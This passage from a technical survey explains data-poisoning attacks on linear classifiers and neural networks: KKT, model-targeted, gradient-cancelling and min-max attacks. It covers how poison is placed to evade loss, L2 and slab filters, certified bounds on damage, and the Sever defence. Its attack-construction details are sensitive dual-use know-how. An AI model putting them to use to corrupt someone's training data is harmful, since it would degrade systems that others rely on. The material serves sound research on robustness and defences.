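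In practice, the attacker can do without a guarantee because each attempt takes little computation. The nine values of r and eleven thresholds gave 99 candidates for Enron. Koh and colleagues dropped every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than some other candidate, which left 48. The attacker tries seven splits for each of these, solving 336 convex problems in total, and keeps the poison that does the most damage.

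### Constraining the loss filter

A known decoy also lets the attacker plan for the loss filter, which the influence attack evades partly by luck. In the influence attack, the filter's preliminary model θ₀ changes whenever the poisoned points move. The attacker also can't usefully require a low loss under the current model, because points that the model already fits can't move it far. In the KKT attack, θ₀ should end up close to φ if the attack works. The attacker can therefore require ℓ(φ; x, y) < τ(y) for both points, which for the hinge loss is one more linear constraint.

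Together with the earlier inequalities, this constraint keeps each poisoned point's margin under the decoy between 1 − τ(y) and 1. The poisoned model therefore fits the poisoned points fairly well. A defender who deletes the emails it fits worst will probably delete genuine ones, because the decoy misclassifies many of them.

The method relies on knowing how the defender trains. Koh and colleagues tested their attacks on a defender who made one pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, and on one who used the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. An attacker who is unsure of the defender's training procedure should therefore use a stricter loss threshold than the calculated one.

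### Results and drawbacks

With 3% poison, the KKT attack raised the test error on Enron to 22.5%, compared with 18.3% for the influence attack. It was also fast enough to run on IMDB, where 750 poisoned reviews raised the error from 11.9% to 27.8%. Koh and colleagues constrained the poisoned points to pass the L2, slab and loss filters, and relied on placing the points close together to evade the other two.

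The KKT and influence attacks differed much more in speed than in damage. To reach a test error of 17% on Enron against the L2 filter, the KKT attack took 27 seconds without a graphics card, while the influence attack took 286 minutes with one. The KKT attack does not need to compute H⁻¹g, and it solves convex problems instead of increasing a non-convex objective step by step.

The most successful attacks sometimes fell short of their decoys, because aiming for a decoy with a very high test error and missing it could do more damage than exactly reaching one with a modest error. In the example with the mean, an attacker limited to numbers below 4 who aims for 0.3 gets 0.117, which is still more than if they had aimed for 0.1 and reached it.

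The attack has three drawbacks. It needs the cancellation problem to be convex. This is a stronger condition than a convex training loss, and logistic regression does not meet it. The recipe for decoys also ignores the filters, so all the candidates could be unreachable against a more elaborate defence. Finally, the search over splits becomes impractical with more than two classes. An attack on an SVM that classifies ten digits may need 90 distinct points, and the number of ways to divide the poison among them grows exponentially with the number of points.

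The second half of the attack works for any decoy φ, regardless of why the attacker chose it. For example, an attacker who wants a few particular emails to reach people's inboxes can pick a decoy that misclassifies only those emails.

### Adding one point at a time

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, made this second half into an attack of its own. Their method takes a target model φ from any source and does not need to know in advance how many points the attacker can add. It repeats three steps:

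1. The attacker trains a model θ on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. They search all valid inputs for the point (x, y) with the largest gap ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(φ; x, y).
3. They add that point to the poison.

The attacker chooses a point that the current model fits badly and the target model fits well. Adding it raises the current model's training loss more than the target's, so the next round of training tends to move towards the target.

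With the 100 numbers, the attack starts at θ = 0 and aims for 0.3. The gap is largest at the highest number allowed, so with a limit of 4 the attack keeps adding 4s. After eight of them the mean is 32/108, or about 0.296. A ninth would overshoot to 0.330. The largest gap would then be at the lowest number allowed, so the attack would add a −4. The overshoots eventually shrink, because each new number carries less weight in a larger data set.

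Suya and colleagues prove that the attack converges to any target that some training set could produce, provided the loss is convex and the regularisation suitable. They measure the distance to the target by the largest gap at any valid input, the same quantity the attacker searches for in step 2. After T points, this distance is at most

(α(T) + S(φ) − S(θ_c)) / (γT),

where S is the total loss on the clean data, γ is a constant that depends on the target and the task, and α(T) is the "regret", a quantity from the theory of online learning.

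In online learning, a player picks a set of weights each round, an opponent then reveals a data point, and the player incurs the loss on it. The regret is the player's total loss after T rounds minus that of the best fixed set of weights. A defender who retrains after every new point plays this game by always choosing the weights that would have been best so far. Under the theorem's conditions, the regret of this strategy grows only like log T. If the gap between the current model and φ stayed above 0.1 at every step, the player's total loss on the poisoned points would be at least 0.1 × T higher than φ's. That difference eventually exceeds any multiple of log T, so the gap has to shrink. The resulting rate is log T/T, although the paper's abstract gives a slower one, 1/√T.

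The bound also supports the method for generating decoys. The term S(φ) − S(θ_c) is the target's extra loss on the clean data, so reaching a target that fits the clean data well takes fewer poisoning points.

Suya and colleagues ran their attack until it came close to the target model, then gave the KKT attack the same target and the same number of points. One set of targets used Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person's income is above $50,000. For each target, the attacker wanted the model to classify everyone in one cluster of low earners as high earners. On an SVM, with 1,866 points added to 15,682 clean ones, the new attack reduced accuracy on the first cluster from 100% to 0.5%, and the KKT attack reduced it to 15.4%. The difference was much greater on logistic regression, where the KKT attack's optimisation problem is no longer convex. Accuracy on the second cluster fell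 to 0.5% under the new attack but only to 95.8% under the KKT attack.

For indiscriminate attacks on SVMs, the two methods were about equal. On Dogfish, 169 points lowered accuracy to 71.7% with the new attack and 71.8% with the KKT attack. On the most ambitious MNIST-1-7 target, the KKT attack did more damage, lowering accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 85.9% for the new attack. Adding points one at a time therefore helps mainly with models that the KKT attack can't handle and in attacks on particular groups.

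Suya and colleagues did not test their attack against any filter. An attacker who expects a filter can restrict the search in step 2 to the filter's feasible set, as with the limit of 4 above, but would then need more poisoning points. Suya and colleagues suggest that defences could work by limiting the search in this way.

### How much poison a target requires

The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of points that any attack needs to produce a given model. Take some other model θ that fits the clean data better than φ. The defender will learn φ only if the poisoned points make up the difference, and each of them can contribute at most the largest gap in loss between the two models. Leaving out the regularisation terms, the number of poisoned points must be at least

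(S(φ) − S(θ)) / (largest value of ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(φ; x, y)).

This holds for every θ, so the attacker can try many and keep the highest answer. In the example with a limit of 4, comparing the target of 0.3 with the clean mean of 0 gives 4.5/1.155, or 3.9 points. Comparing it with 0.296, the mean after eight added points, gives about 8.05. So no attacker can reach the target with eight points, and nine are enough if each is about 3.63. The models the attack trains along the way are useful for this comparison because the later ones lie close to the target.

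For the SVMs on Adult, the bound was close to the number of points the attack used. For the first cluster, the bound was 1,667 points and the attack used 1,866. On MNIST-1-7, the attack used 1,737 points to reach an error of 5.4%, and the model it produced required at least 874, or 6.7% of the clean data. No attack could therefore produce that model with 3% poison, even without a filter. This fits the earlier evidence that MNIST-1-7 resists small amounts of poison, but the bound applies only to this model, and a different model with the same error might need fewer points.

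Suya and colleagues could not compute a valid bound for logistic regression, where finding the largest gap is itself a hard problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a threshold that needs no search. It follows from the cancellation condition g + ε · (average poisoned gradient) = 0, where g now stands for the whole clean gradient at φ. Multiplying both sides by φ turns this into a condition on single numbers. For logistic regression, a poisoned point with margin m under the target then contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ). This is never lower than about −0.28, a value it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. The poison can therefore cancel the clean gradient only if

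ε ≥ τ = φᵀg / 0.28.

When φᵀg is positive, training on the clean data alone would shrink the weights, so the poisoned points have to keep them at their full length. A point can help only if the target model classifies it correctly. Its effect is small when its margin is small, and also when its margin is large, because its loss is then close to zero. Each point's contribution is therefore limited, however far away it is placed. The hinge loss has a similar limit. A point has no effect once its margin exceeds 1, so it can contribute at most 1.

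Least-squares regression has no such limit, because a point's push grows with its error. If no filter removed it, an attacker could move the mean of the 100 numbers to 0.3 by adding a single number at 30.3.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold on a two-dimensional data set of 200 points, using target models that misclassify every point. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the poison fraction reached τ, but not at lower fractions.

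This threshold limits which weights an attacker can produce but does not directly limit the damage. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier makes the model less confident without changing any prediction, yet it can lower τ a great deal. In a three-point example from the paper, one target requires poison amounting to at least 67% of the clean data, but halving that target's weights removes the need for any poison, because training on the clean data already produces the halved weights. So an attacker who can place points at any distance may still do great damage with very few of them by aiming for a less confident model.

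### Gradient cancelling on neural networks

Lu and colleagues wanted to know why indiscriminate poisoning does so little to neural networks. Their attack TGDA, published in 2022, lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on handwritten digits by only 1.1 percentage points with 3% poison. Overwriting the network's weights directly could lower it by nearly 25 points with a change of similar size. Either the existing attacks were poor, or no realistic amount of poison could produce such weights.

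One extension of the KKT attack uses corrupted weights as its target. These come from a 2020 method that directly changes a trained network's weights, within a set limit, to raise its loss. The attacker starts with a random sample of clean training images and adjusts their pixels by gradient descent to minimize the total gradient at the target, leaving the labels unchanged. Because the target is fixed, the attacker retrains the network only at the end, to measure the damage, rather than at each step.

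The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points. At a poison fraction of 100%, there are as many poisoned images as clean ones.

| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | Loss at the target itself | τ | Gradient cancelling, 3% | Gradient cancelling, 100% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 20.0 | 2.48 | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
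| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 1.08 | 13.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

Both explanations are partly right. Gradient cancelling did two to nine times as much damage as TGDA with the same 3% of poison, so the older attack was far from the best possible. But gradient cancelling came close to the full damage of its targets only with very large amounts of poison. As with the KKT attack, it still did considerable harm when it fell short of the target. Halving the target weights raised the loss at 3% poison from 23 to 44 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 12 for the convolutional network.

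The values of τ in the table are guides, not proven limits. Lu and colleagues computed them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The limits they can prove are about four times lower for ten classes and about eleven times lower for TinyImageNet. For neural networks, they prove only that the target is out of reach below this limit; it may be out of reach above it too.

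Neural networks also make it harder to control where training ends. A regularised SVM has a single best set of weights, so cancelling the gradient at the decoy guarantees that training ends there. A neural network has many sets of weights where the gradient is zero, so training from a fresh start may not reach the decoy. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, note that a retrained network may settle far from the model the attacker planned for, depending on its initial weights, architecture and training algorithm. They therefore design the poison for the least favourable model near the expected one.

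The figures for gradient cancelling also come from attacks that could use pixel values outside the range of the clean images, which a simple validity check would catch. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned images to that range, the damage at 3% fell by about half for logistic regression, to 11.3 points, and fell to 5.9 points for the convolutional network, still well above TGDA. Deleting the points with the highest estimated influence on the model reduced the damage for logistic regression only from 22.8 to 22.0 points, though Sever reduced it by considerably more.

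None of these defences scores points by their distance from the clean data. A filter that did might do better when there is little poison. In a linear-regression experiment, Lu and colleagues found that the poisoned points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them. The same is true in the example of the 100 numbers, where an attacker with thirty points can reach a mean of 0.3 by placing them at 1.3, but one with three points has to place them at 10.3.

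## The min-max attack and the limits it proves

The third attack of Koh and colleagues, min-max, came from a method for testing defences. A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one, so in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang wanted an upper bound, which they call a certificate, on the damage that any attacker could do to a classifier trained on filtered data. The same calculation also produces a set of poisoned points whose damage often comes close to the bound. Koh and colleagues later turned this by-product into the most damaging of their three attacks.

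### Replacing the test loss

Poisoning is a two-level problem because the attacker wants to raise the test loss, while the defender's training minimises the training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues remove the mismatch by replacing the test loss with the training loss. Write ℓ(θ; C) and ℓ(θ; P) for a model's average loss on the clean and the poisoned points. The replacement takes three steps:

1. If the test data come from the same source as the clean training data and the model does not overfit, the test loss is close to ℓ(θ; C).
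2. A loss is never negative, so ℓ(θ; C) is at most ℓ(θ; C) + ε·ℓ(θ; P).
3. If the filter deletes all poison outside the feasible set F and hardly touches the clean data, this sum is also what the defender's training minimises.

The worst test loss that any attacker can cause is therefore at most about

M = max over P inside F of min over θ of [ℓ(θ; C) + ε·ℓ(θ; P)].

The attacker now tries to raise the same quantity that the defender tries to lower, which makes this a saddle-point problem. In M, the attacker chooses first and the defender responds. Reversing the order can only help the attacker, who then sees the model before choosing the poison. This gives

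M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = ℓ(θ; C) + ε · (the highest loss ℓ(θ; x, y) of any point in F).

For a fixed model, the attacker does best by putting all the poison on the feasible point that the model fits worst. The attacker can find that point without retraining the model. For an SVM, it is the point with the lowest margin yθᵀx, which the attacker can find by solving one convex problem for each label.

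### An attack and a bound from one computation

The algorithm starts from a model with all weights at zero and repeats three steps, once for each poisoned point:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the poison.
2. Compute U(θ), and keep the lowest value found so far, U*.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers U(θ).

Every value of U(θ) is a valid upper bound on M, so U* is one too. The collected points give a lower bound: if θ̃ is the model that the defender learns from them, then

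ℓ(θ̃; C) + ε·ℓ(θ̃; P) ≤ M ≤ U*.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the upper and lower bounds differ by at most the algorithm's regret divided by the number of poisoned points. As in the convergence proof for the model-targeted attack, the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the gap shrinks toward zero as the data set grows.

The earlier example of 100 numbers with an average of 0 illustrates the bound. Suppose the average of their squares is 1, the loss is ½(θ − x)², and the filter deletes everything outside the range from −4 to 4. At θ = 0, the average clean loss is 0.5 and the worst feasible number has a loss of 8. If the attacker can add four numbers, U(0) = 0.5 + 0.04 × 8 = 0.82, so the loss on the clean data cannot exceed 0.82 whichever four numbers the attacker adds. The bound is loose, because the most harmful choice, four 4s, moves the mean to 0.154 and raises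 the clean loss only to 0.512.

### The conditions on the certificate

The bound holds for every attack, including unknown ones, but only under certain conditions. The most restrictive is that the feasible set must be fixed in advance, so that the poison cannot affect it. The oracle filter of Steinhardt and colleagues, which combines the L2 and slab filters and knows the true class centres, meets this condition. No real defender has such a filter, but if an attack gets past it, a real filter of the same kind is probably vulnerable too.

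The first and third steps of the argument are approximations. The first is accurate if the weights are small and there is plenty of data. If the weights have length at most ρ and the inputs length at most R, the clean training loss and the test loss differ by roughly ρR/√n. Unless this difference is small, the certificate does not cover an attacker who exploits overfitting to a known test set. This limitation may matter on Enron, where the influence attack did far more damage when the attacker knew the test emails. The third step fails if the filter is so strict that it deletes clean points the model needs.

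The bound also requires a convex loss, so it does not cover attacks that could steer a neural network's training into a bad local minimum. Because the defender needs the clean data to compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for comparing filters at the design stage, on data sets known to be clean, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

The certificate was informative for the two image data sets. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a limit on the average hinge loss is also a limit on the error rate. With 30% poison, the limit was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish, and none of the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the error above 4%. Except at small poison fractions, the trained model fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so the term ε·ℓ(θ; P) was close to zero and the second step of the argument loosened the limit only slightly.

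The algorithm put most of its poisoned data close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set, although nothing required the data to cluster. It also did more damage than flipping labels or following the gradient of the test loss. The gradient method seemed to get stuck in local optima.

The text data sets were much easier to attack. On IMDB, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the oracle filter. The gap between attack and bound was wide for Enron and IMDB. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the bound allowing fractional word counts, but the attack had to use whole numbers, and they could only approximate the best whole-number solution. A high bound on text therefore doesn't mean that an attack of that strength exists.

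### Poison that moves the filter

Against a filter fitted on the poisoned data, the attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% at 30% poison. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%.

A small example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 negative points are centred at (0, 0) and 100 positive points at (4, 0). The slab filter measures displacement along the line between the centres, which is horizontal at first. The attacker adds 60 points labelled negative at (8, 4.6), well beyond the positive class. Measured from the clean centres, each has a slab score of 4 × 8 = 32. But the 60 points move the negative centre to about (3, 1.7), and the line from there to the positive centre slopes downwards. From the new negative centre, the poisoned points lie almost at right angles to this line, so their slab score is close to zero. Their distance from their own centre also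 falls from 9.2 to 5.8, which helps them pass the L2 filter. With six points instead of 60, the centre barely moves and the slab score is still about 26.

To find the best attack of this kind, the attacker has to choose all the poisoned points jointly, since each one affects where the filter allows the others to be. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four distinct points are enough for a two-class SVM, two in each class. In each pair, one point has a margin below 1 and affects the weights directly, while the other has a margin above 1 and doesn't, but still shifts the class centre. The filter's rules and the loss depend only on the inner products among seven vectors: the four points, the two clean centres and the model's weights. The attacker can therefore find the best positions by solving a convex problem over a 7 × 7 matrix, however many features the data have. Steinhardt and colleagues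 search for the best division of the poison among the four points by trying random ones.

The proof that the attack must reach the bound no longer applies here, because the average of two feasible sets of poison may not be feasible. The method still gave useful bounds at low poison fractions. With 5% poison or less, the training loss on MNIST-1-7 stayed at or below 0.12, so the data set was fairly safe.

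The influence attack of Koh and colleagues had produced a rise of only 7.5 points on MNIST-1-7 with the same amount of poison. They could not tell whether they had tuned it badly or gradient steps are unsuited to moving a filter, and they did not pursue the question because few attackers could supply so much of the training data.

### Why the basic attack fails against the loss filter

The fixed-filter attack did badly when Koh and colleagues tested it on Enron with 3% poison. Even after they improved its handling of word counts, the loss filter kept the test error to 10.0%.

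The problem is the second step of the argument, which replaces the clean loss with the combined loss on clean and poisoned points. An attacker can raise the combined loss by adding points that no good model can fit. If there are few of them, the trained model fits the clean data instead, so the test loss hardly changes. The poisoned points keep a high loss, so the loss filter deletes them.

In the example with 100 numbers, the algorithm picks a 4 first. This moves the mean up slightly, which makes −4 the worst-fitting number, so the algorithm picks that next and keeps alternating between the two. The combined loss reaches 0.82, the highest possible, but the mean is still 0, so the attack has done no damage. Picking four 4s would have moved the mean, though with a slightly lower combined loss of about 0.81.

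Koh and colleagues repair the attack with the decoy parameters φ from the KKT attack, which they obtain by training on test examples with flipped labels. In each round, the attacker still looks for the point with the highest loss under the current model, but considers only points that satisfy

ℓ(φ; x, y) ≤ τ.

The current model fits such a point badly and the decoy fits it well, so adding it tends to pull training towards the decoy. If training reaches the decoy, the poisoned points have a low loss and pass the loss filter. In the example, suppose the decoy is 0.3 and the limit on the loss under it is 7.5. This limit excludes −4, which has a loss of 9.2 under the decoy, and allows 4, which has a loss of 6.8, so the attacker picks 4 every time.

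The model-targeted attack of the previous section uses the same two losses but subtracts the second from the first, whereas the min-max attack caps the second.

With τ = 0.25 throughout, the repaired attack raised the test error to 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB. Other values of τ gave similar results. However, the attacker needs the test examples as well as the training data to make the decoys, whereas the basic attack uses only the training data.

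Min-max is also the only one of the three attacks that extends easily to many classes, because it picks a label for each point it adds and so doesn't have to search over splits. Koh and colleagues ran it on all ten MNIST digits, where an SVM trained on clean data has 7.5% error. Adding 3% poison, or 1,800 images, raised the error to 15.2% against the L2 filter and 13.7% against the loss filter.

### The three attacks compared

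The errors in the table are for Enron with 3% poison, against the most effective of the five filters. The times are how long each attack took to reach a test error of 17% against the L2 filter.

| Attack | Test error | Time | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | A convex feasible set; no decoy | Slow, and can get stuck in a local optimum |
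| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | A good decoy and a convex cancellation problem | Impractical with many classes |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | A good decoy and a way to find the worst feasible point | Works only as an indiscriminate attack |

The difference between KKT and min-max is too small to mean much, because the random rounding of word counts changes the results slightly from run to run. The choice depends more on the task. Min-max uses the training loss as a stand-in for the test loss, so it doesn't suit an attacker who wants errors on a few chosen emails. The other two attacks can handle that case without modification. But min-max doesn't need a convex feasible set, as long as the attacker can find the feasible point with the highest loss. The 28 minutes was the time for min-max's first decoy, which already gave an error of 23.0%.

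### When the defender trains differently

In all these results, the attacker knows exactly how the defender trains. Koh and colleagues also tested an attacker who is wrong about this. They built the poison for an Enron classifier assuming a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09, then trained the defender's model with values from 0.009 to 0.9.

Against the L2 filter, test error generally rose with the defender's regularisation strength, λ. The filter does not depend on the trained model, so the same poisoned emails passed it at every λ, and the whole difference in error came from training. Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks do not depend on overfitting, because stronger regularisation would have weakened them if they did.

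Weaker regularisation helped the defender more against some attacks than others. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused an error below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. Koh and colleagues therefore advise attackers to plan for less regularisation than they expect the defender to use, and suggest that defenders might want to use less than they otherwise would.

The loss filter behaved differently because it depends on the defender's trained model. If that model differs from the one the attacker expected, poisoned emails that should have had a low loss can have a high one, and the filter deletes them. Raising λ could therefore make the loss filter more effective while weakening the L2 filter. The min-max attack was an exception at first, doing more damage against the loss filter as λ rose above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that its fixed ceiling τ left more room for error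 than the KKT attack's threshold, which follows the distribution of losses under the decoy.

The same dependence on the trained model explains why the loss filter also became more effective again when the defender changed the optimiser or the loss function. A defender could perhaps exploit this by varying the training procedure unpredictably. An attacker could respond by setting a stricter ceiling on the loss of the poisoned points to allow for this variation, but Koh and colleagues did not test how much damage such an attack could still do.

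### Why some data sets resist

The damage from poisoning depends more on the data set than on the attack. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), Suya, Zhang and colleagues ran the influence, KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks on seven data sets with no filter. With 3% poison, the four attacks usually did similar damage to the same data set, but the damage differed more than tenfold between data sets.

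Steinhardt and colleagues had already suggested that the IMDB result is due to the dataset's huge number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. Suya and colleagues make this idea measurable. They start with an idealised case in which each class is a bell curve on a line, the attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u, and the classifier consists of a threshold and a choice of which side is positive. They prove that the attacker does best by placing all the poison at the two ends of the range, with the wrong labels.

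If the range is wide enough, this poison makes the classifier swap the two sides, so a classifier with 1% error then has 99% error. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the threshold. Swapping the sides and shifting the threshold are both harder when the classes are far apart compared with their spread. A smaller u also makes the swap less likely.

For real data, Suya and colleagues project everything onto the weight vector w of the clean model, so that each point becomes the single number wᵀx. They then measure three quantities:

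- the separation, which is the distance between the two class averages,
- the spread, which is the standard deviation within the classes,
- the feasible range, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values of wᵀx that any allowed point can have.

The bound from the min-max attack shows why these should matter. Evaluating U(θ) at the clean model limits the error after poisoning to at most

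(average clean loss) + ε · (1 + feasible range)

for the hinge loss. Well-separated classes with little spread keep the first term small. With 3% poison, a feasible range of 10 adds 0.33 to the bound. A range of 100 adds 3.03, at which point the bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1.

The table gives the results for SVMs. Dividing the separation by each of the other two quantities makes the data sets comparable, and a higher ratio should mean a safer data set.

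| Data set | Error without poison | Rise with 3% poison, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ feasible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

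For the last row, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary. This cut the error without poison to 0.2% but left the data set as vulnerable as before. Adult, by contrast, had an error of 21.5% before any attack, and poisoning raised it by only 3.2 points. So a model can classify nearly every email correctly and still be easy to poison if the classes are close together compared with how far away an attacker can place points.

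The two ratios separate the robust data sets from the very vulnerable ones but do not rank them exactly. Adult has the highest ratios, but its error rose more than it did for the two safest digit pairs. Adult's ratios also match its small rise in error only because Suya and colleagues computed them on test points that the clean model classifies correctly. Seven data sets, two of them versions of Enron, are too few to establish a cause, and Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation. They report that in a preliminary test on MNIST-1-7, gradually changing one factor while holding the other fixed also gradually changed the damage.

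The feasible range also helps explain the effect of the L2 and slab filters. Without them, the best attack raised the error on Enron from 2.9% to 34.8%. With both, it raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filters limited how far away the attacker could place emails, which raised the ratio of separation to feasible range from 0.01 to 0.11. They could not move spam and legitimate mail further apart, and the ratio of separation to spread hardly changed.

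Better features might do that. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. The attacker could poison only the linear classifier's training data, and the networks that supplied the features had trained on clean images.

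## Sever: a robust training method tested on these attacks

The five filters score each point by its features or its loss, and an attacker who knows the rule can make poisoned points that pass. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) presents a method, also called Sever, that scores each point by how hard it pushes the trained model. The method trains a model on all the data, including the poison, then deletes the points that push the model hard in a common direction and trains again. The paper's experiments on classifiers use poison made with the method of Koh and colleagues, whose attacks came out in 2018, the same year as the paper's first version.

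The condition behind the KKT attack shows why poisoned points should be detectable from their gradients. Training ends at a decoy φ only if the poisoned points' gradients cancel the clean ones. If the clean gradients at φ average g, and we ignore regularisation, the poisoned gradients must average −g/ε, so the fewer poisoned points there are, the larger their average gradient must be. With 3% poison and a g of length 0.3, that average has a length of 10. The attacker can combine features and labels in many ways, but every combination must produce this same average gradient.

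### From gradients to outlier scores

Sever repeats the following steps:

1. The defender trains a model θ on the points that remain.
2. They compute the gradient of each point's loss at θ. For an SVM this is −yx if the point's margin is below 1, and zero if the margin is higher.
3. They subtract the average gradient from each point's gradient.
4. They find the direction v in which these centred gradients have the largest total squared length. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one row per point.
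5. They give each point the score τ = (centred gradient · v)².
6. They delete points with the highest scores and go back to step 1.

Besides training the model repeatedly, Sever only has to compute one singular vector per round, which standard software can do. It works with any model that has gradients, including neural networks.

Sever and the SVD filter both use singular vectors, but they delete opposite kinds of points. The SVD filter deletes points that lie far from the span of the data's leading directions, so a tight cluster of poison can evade it by creating a leading direction of its own. Sever deletes the points whose gradients lie furthest along the leading direction of the gradients. Clustering the poison therefore makes it easier for Sever to find, provided the clustered points still influence the model.

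Diakonikolas and colleagues describe two versions of step 6. In the version their theorem covers, the defender stops once the average score falls below a multiple of σ², where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients. Otherwise, the defender draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and deletes every point whose score reaches it. (The pseudocode uses the sum of the scores and σ, but the proof needs the average and σ².) In the simpler version used in the experiments, the defender deletes a fixed share p of the points in each round and stops after r rounds. For classifiers, the defender centres the gradients and deletes points separately in each class.

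### A worked example

Suppose the gradients of 10,000 clean points have 100 dimensions and a variance of 1 in every direction. A typical clean gradient lies √100 = 10 from the clean average. An attacker adds 500 points whose gradients also lie 10 from that average, but all in the same direction. A filter that measures each gradient's distance from the average can't tell the two groups apart.

The poison moves the average gradient by 10 × 500/10,500, or about 0.48. After centring, the poisoned gradients lie 9.52 along the attacker's direction, giving each a squared projection of about 91. The clean points' squared projections average about 1.2. Over all 10,500 points, the average squared projection is 5.5 in this direction and about 1 in every other, so the top singular vector lies almost exactly along the attacker's direction. Sever then uses a random threshold to delete all 500 poisoned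 points and, on average, about 135 clean ones.

The attacker could avoid this by spreading the 500 points over 100 perpendicular directions, five in each. The poison would then add only about 0.05 to the average squared projection in each direction, too little to notice. But because the pushes would no longer all point the same way, their sum would have a length of 500 instead of 5,000 and would move the average gradient by only 0.048, a tenth as much as before.

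### The guarantee

The theorem uses the same trade-off between harm and visibility. If a share ε of the points lies at a distance D from the rest, it moves the average by about εD and adds about εD² to the variance. If the variance must stay below σ², D can be at most σ/√ε, so the average can move by at most σ√ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 5%, this limit is about 0.22.

This limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, d. Under a distance filter, the attacker can place points as far out as typical clean ones, at about √d, and so move the average by ε√d. With ε = 0.05, that shift is 0.5 in 100 dimensions and 5 in 10,000. Under Sever, the limit is 0.22 in both cases, up to a constant factor.

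The theorem requires that, at every model the training could reach, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average lie within σ√ε of the average gradient for the whole population the data come from. Under these conditions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a model at which the population's average gradient has length at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ is the training algorithm's tolerance and O(·) hides a constant factor. This holds even if the attacker replaces clean points as well as adding bad ones.

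The proof first shows that each round deletes, on average, at least as many bad points as good ones whenever the average score is above the stopping threshold. In that case the bad points account for at least half of the total score, and the random threshold makes the expected number of points deleted from each group proportional to that group's total score. When the procedure stops, the variance is low, so by the argument above, the remaining bad points can't have moved the average gradient far. But the proof allows Sever to delete up to 11 times as many points as the attacker corrupted, which is a third of the data when ε is 3%.

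If the loss is convex, a small average gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. But a neural network can also have a small average gradient at a bad local minimum, so the guarantee would still hold if an attacker steered training into one.

Even for SVMs, the theorem is too weak to predict anything about a data set such as Enron, so the case for using Sever on such data rests on experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that the features have a mean square of at most 1 in every direction and that few points lie close to any hyperplane. They show that Sever's average hinge loss exceeds the best possible by at most O(ε^¼). For ε = 3%, ε^¼ is 0.42, so even before counting the hidden constant, the bound would allow the error to rise by tens of percentage points. The theorem also requires on the order of d·log(d/ε)/ε points, which is about two million for Enron's 5,116 features,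 and Enron has 4,137 training emails.

### An attack that makes a regression predict zero

The first experiments use ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. It minimises the sum of ½(y − θᵀx)² over the training points, plus a penalty on large weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues devised an attack that makes the model learn θ = 0, so it predicts zero for every input.

At θ = 0, a point's gradient is −yx, and the penalty's gradient is zero. Write s for the sum of yx over the clean points. Training ends at zero if the poisoned points' products yx add up to −s. With n_b poisoned points, the attacker gives each of them

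x_b = s/(α·n_b) and y_b = −β.

The products then add up to −(β/α)s, which cancels s exactly when α = β. The penalty gives the objective a single minimum, so the defender must learn the zero model. This is a KKT attack that uses the zero model as its decoy and is simple enough to solve by hand.

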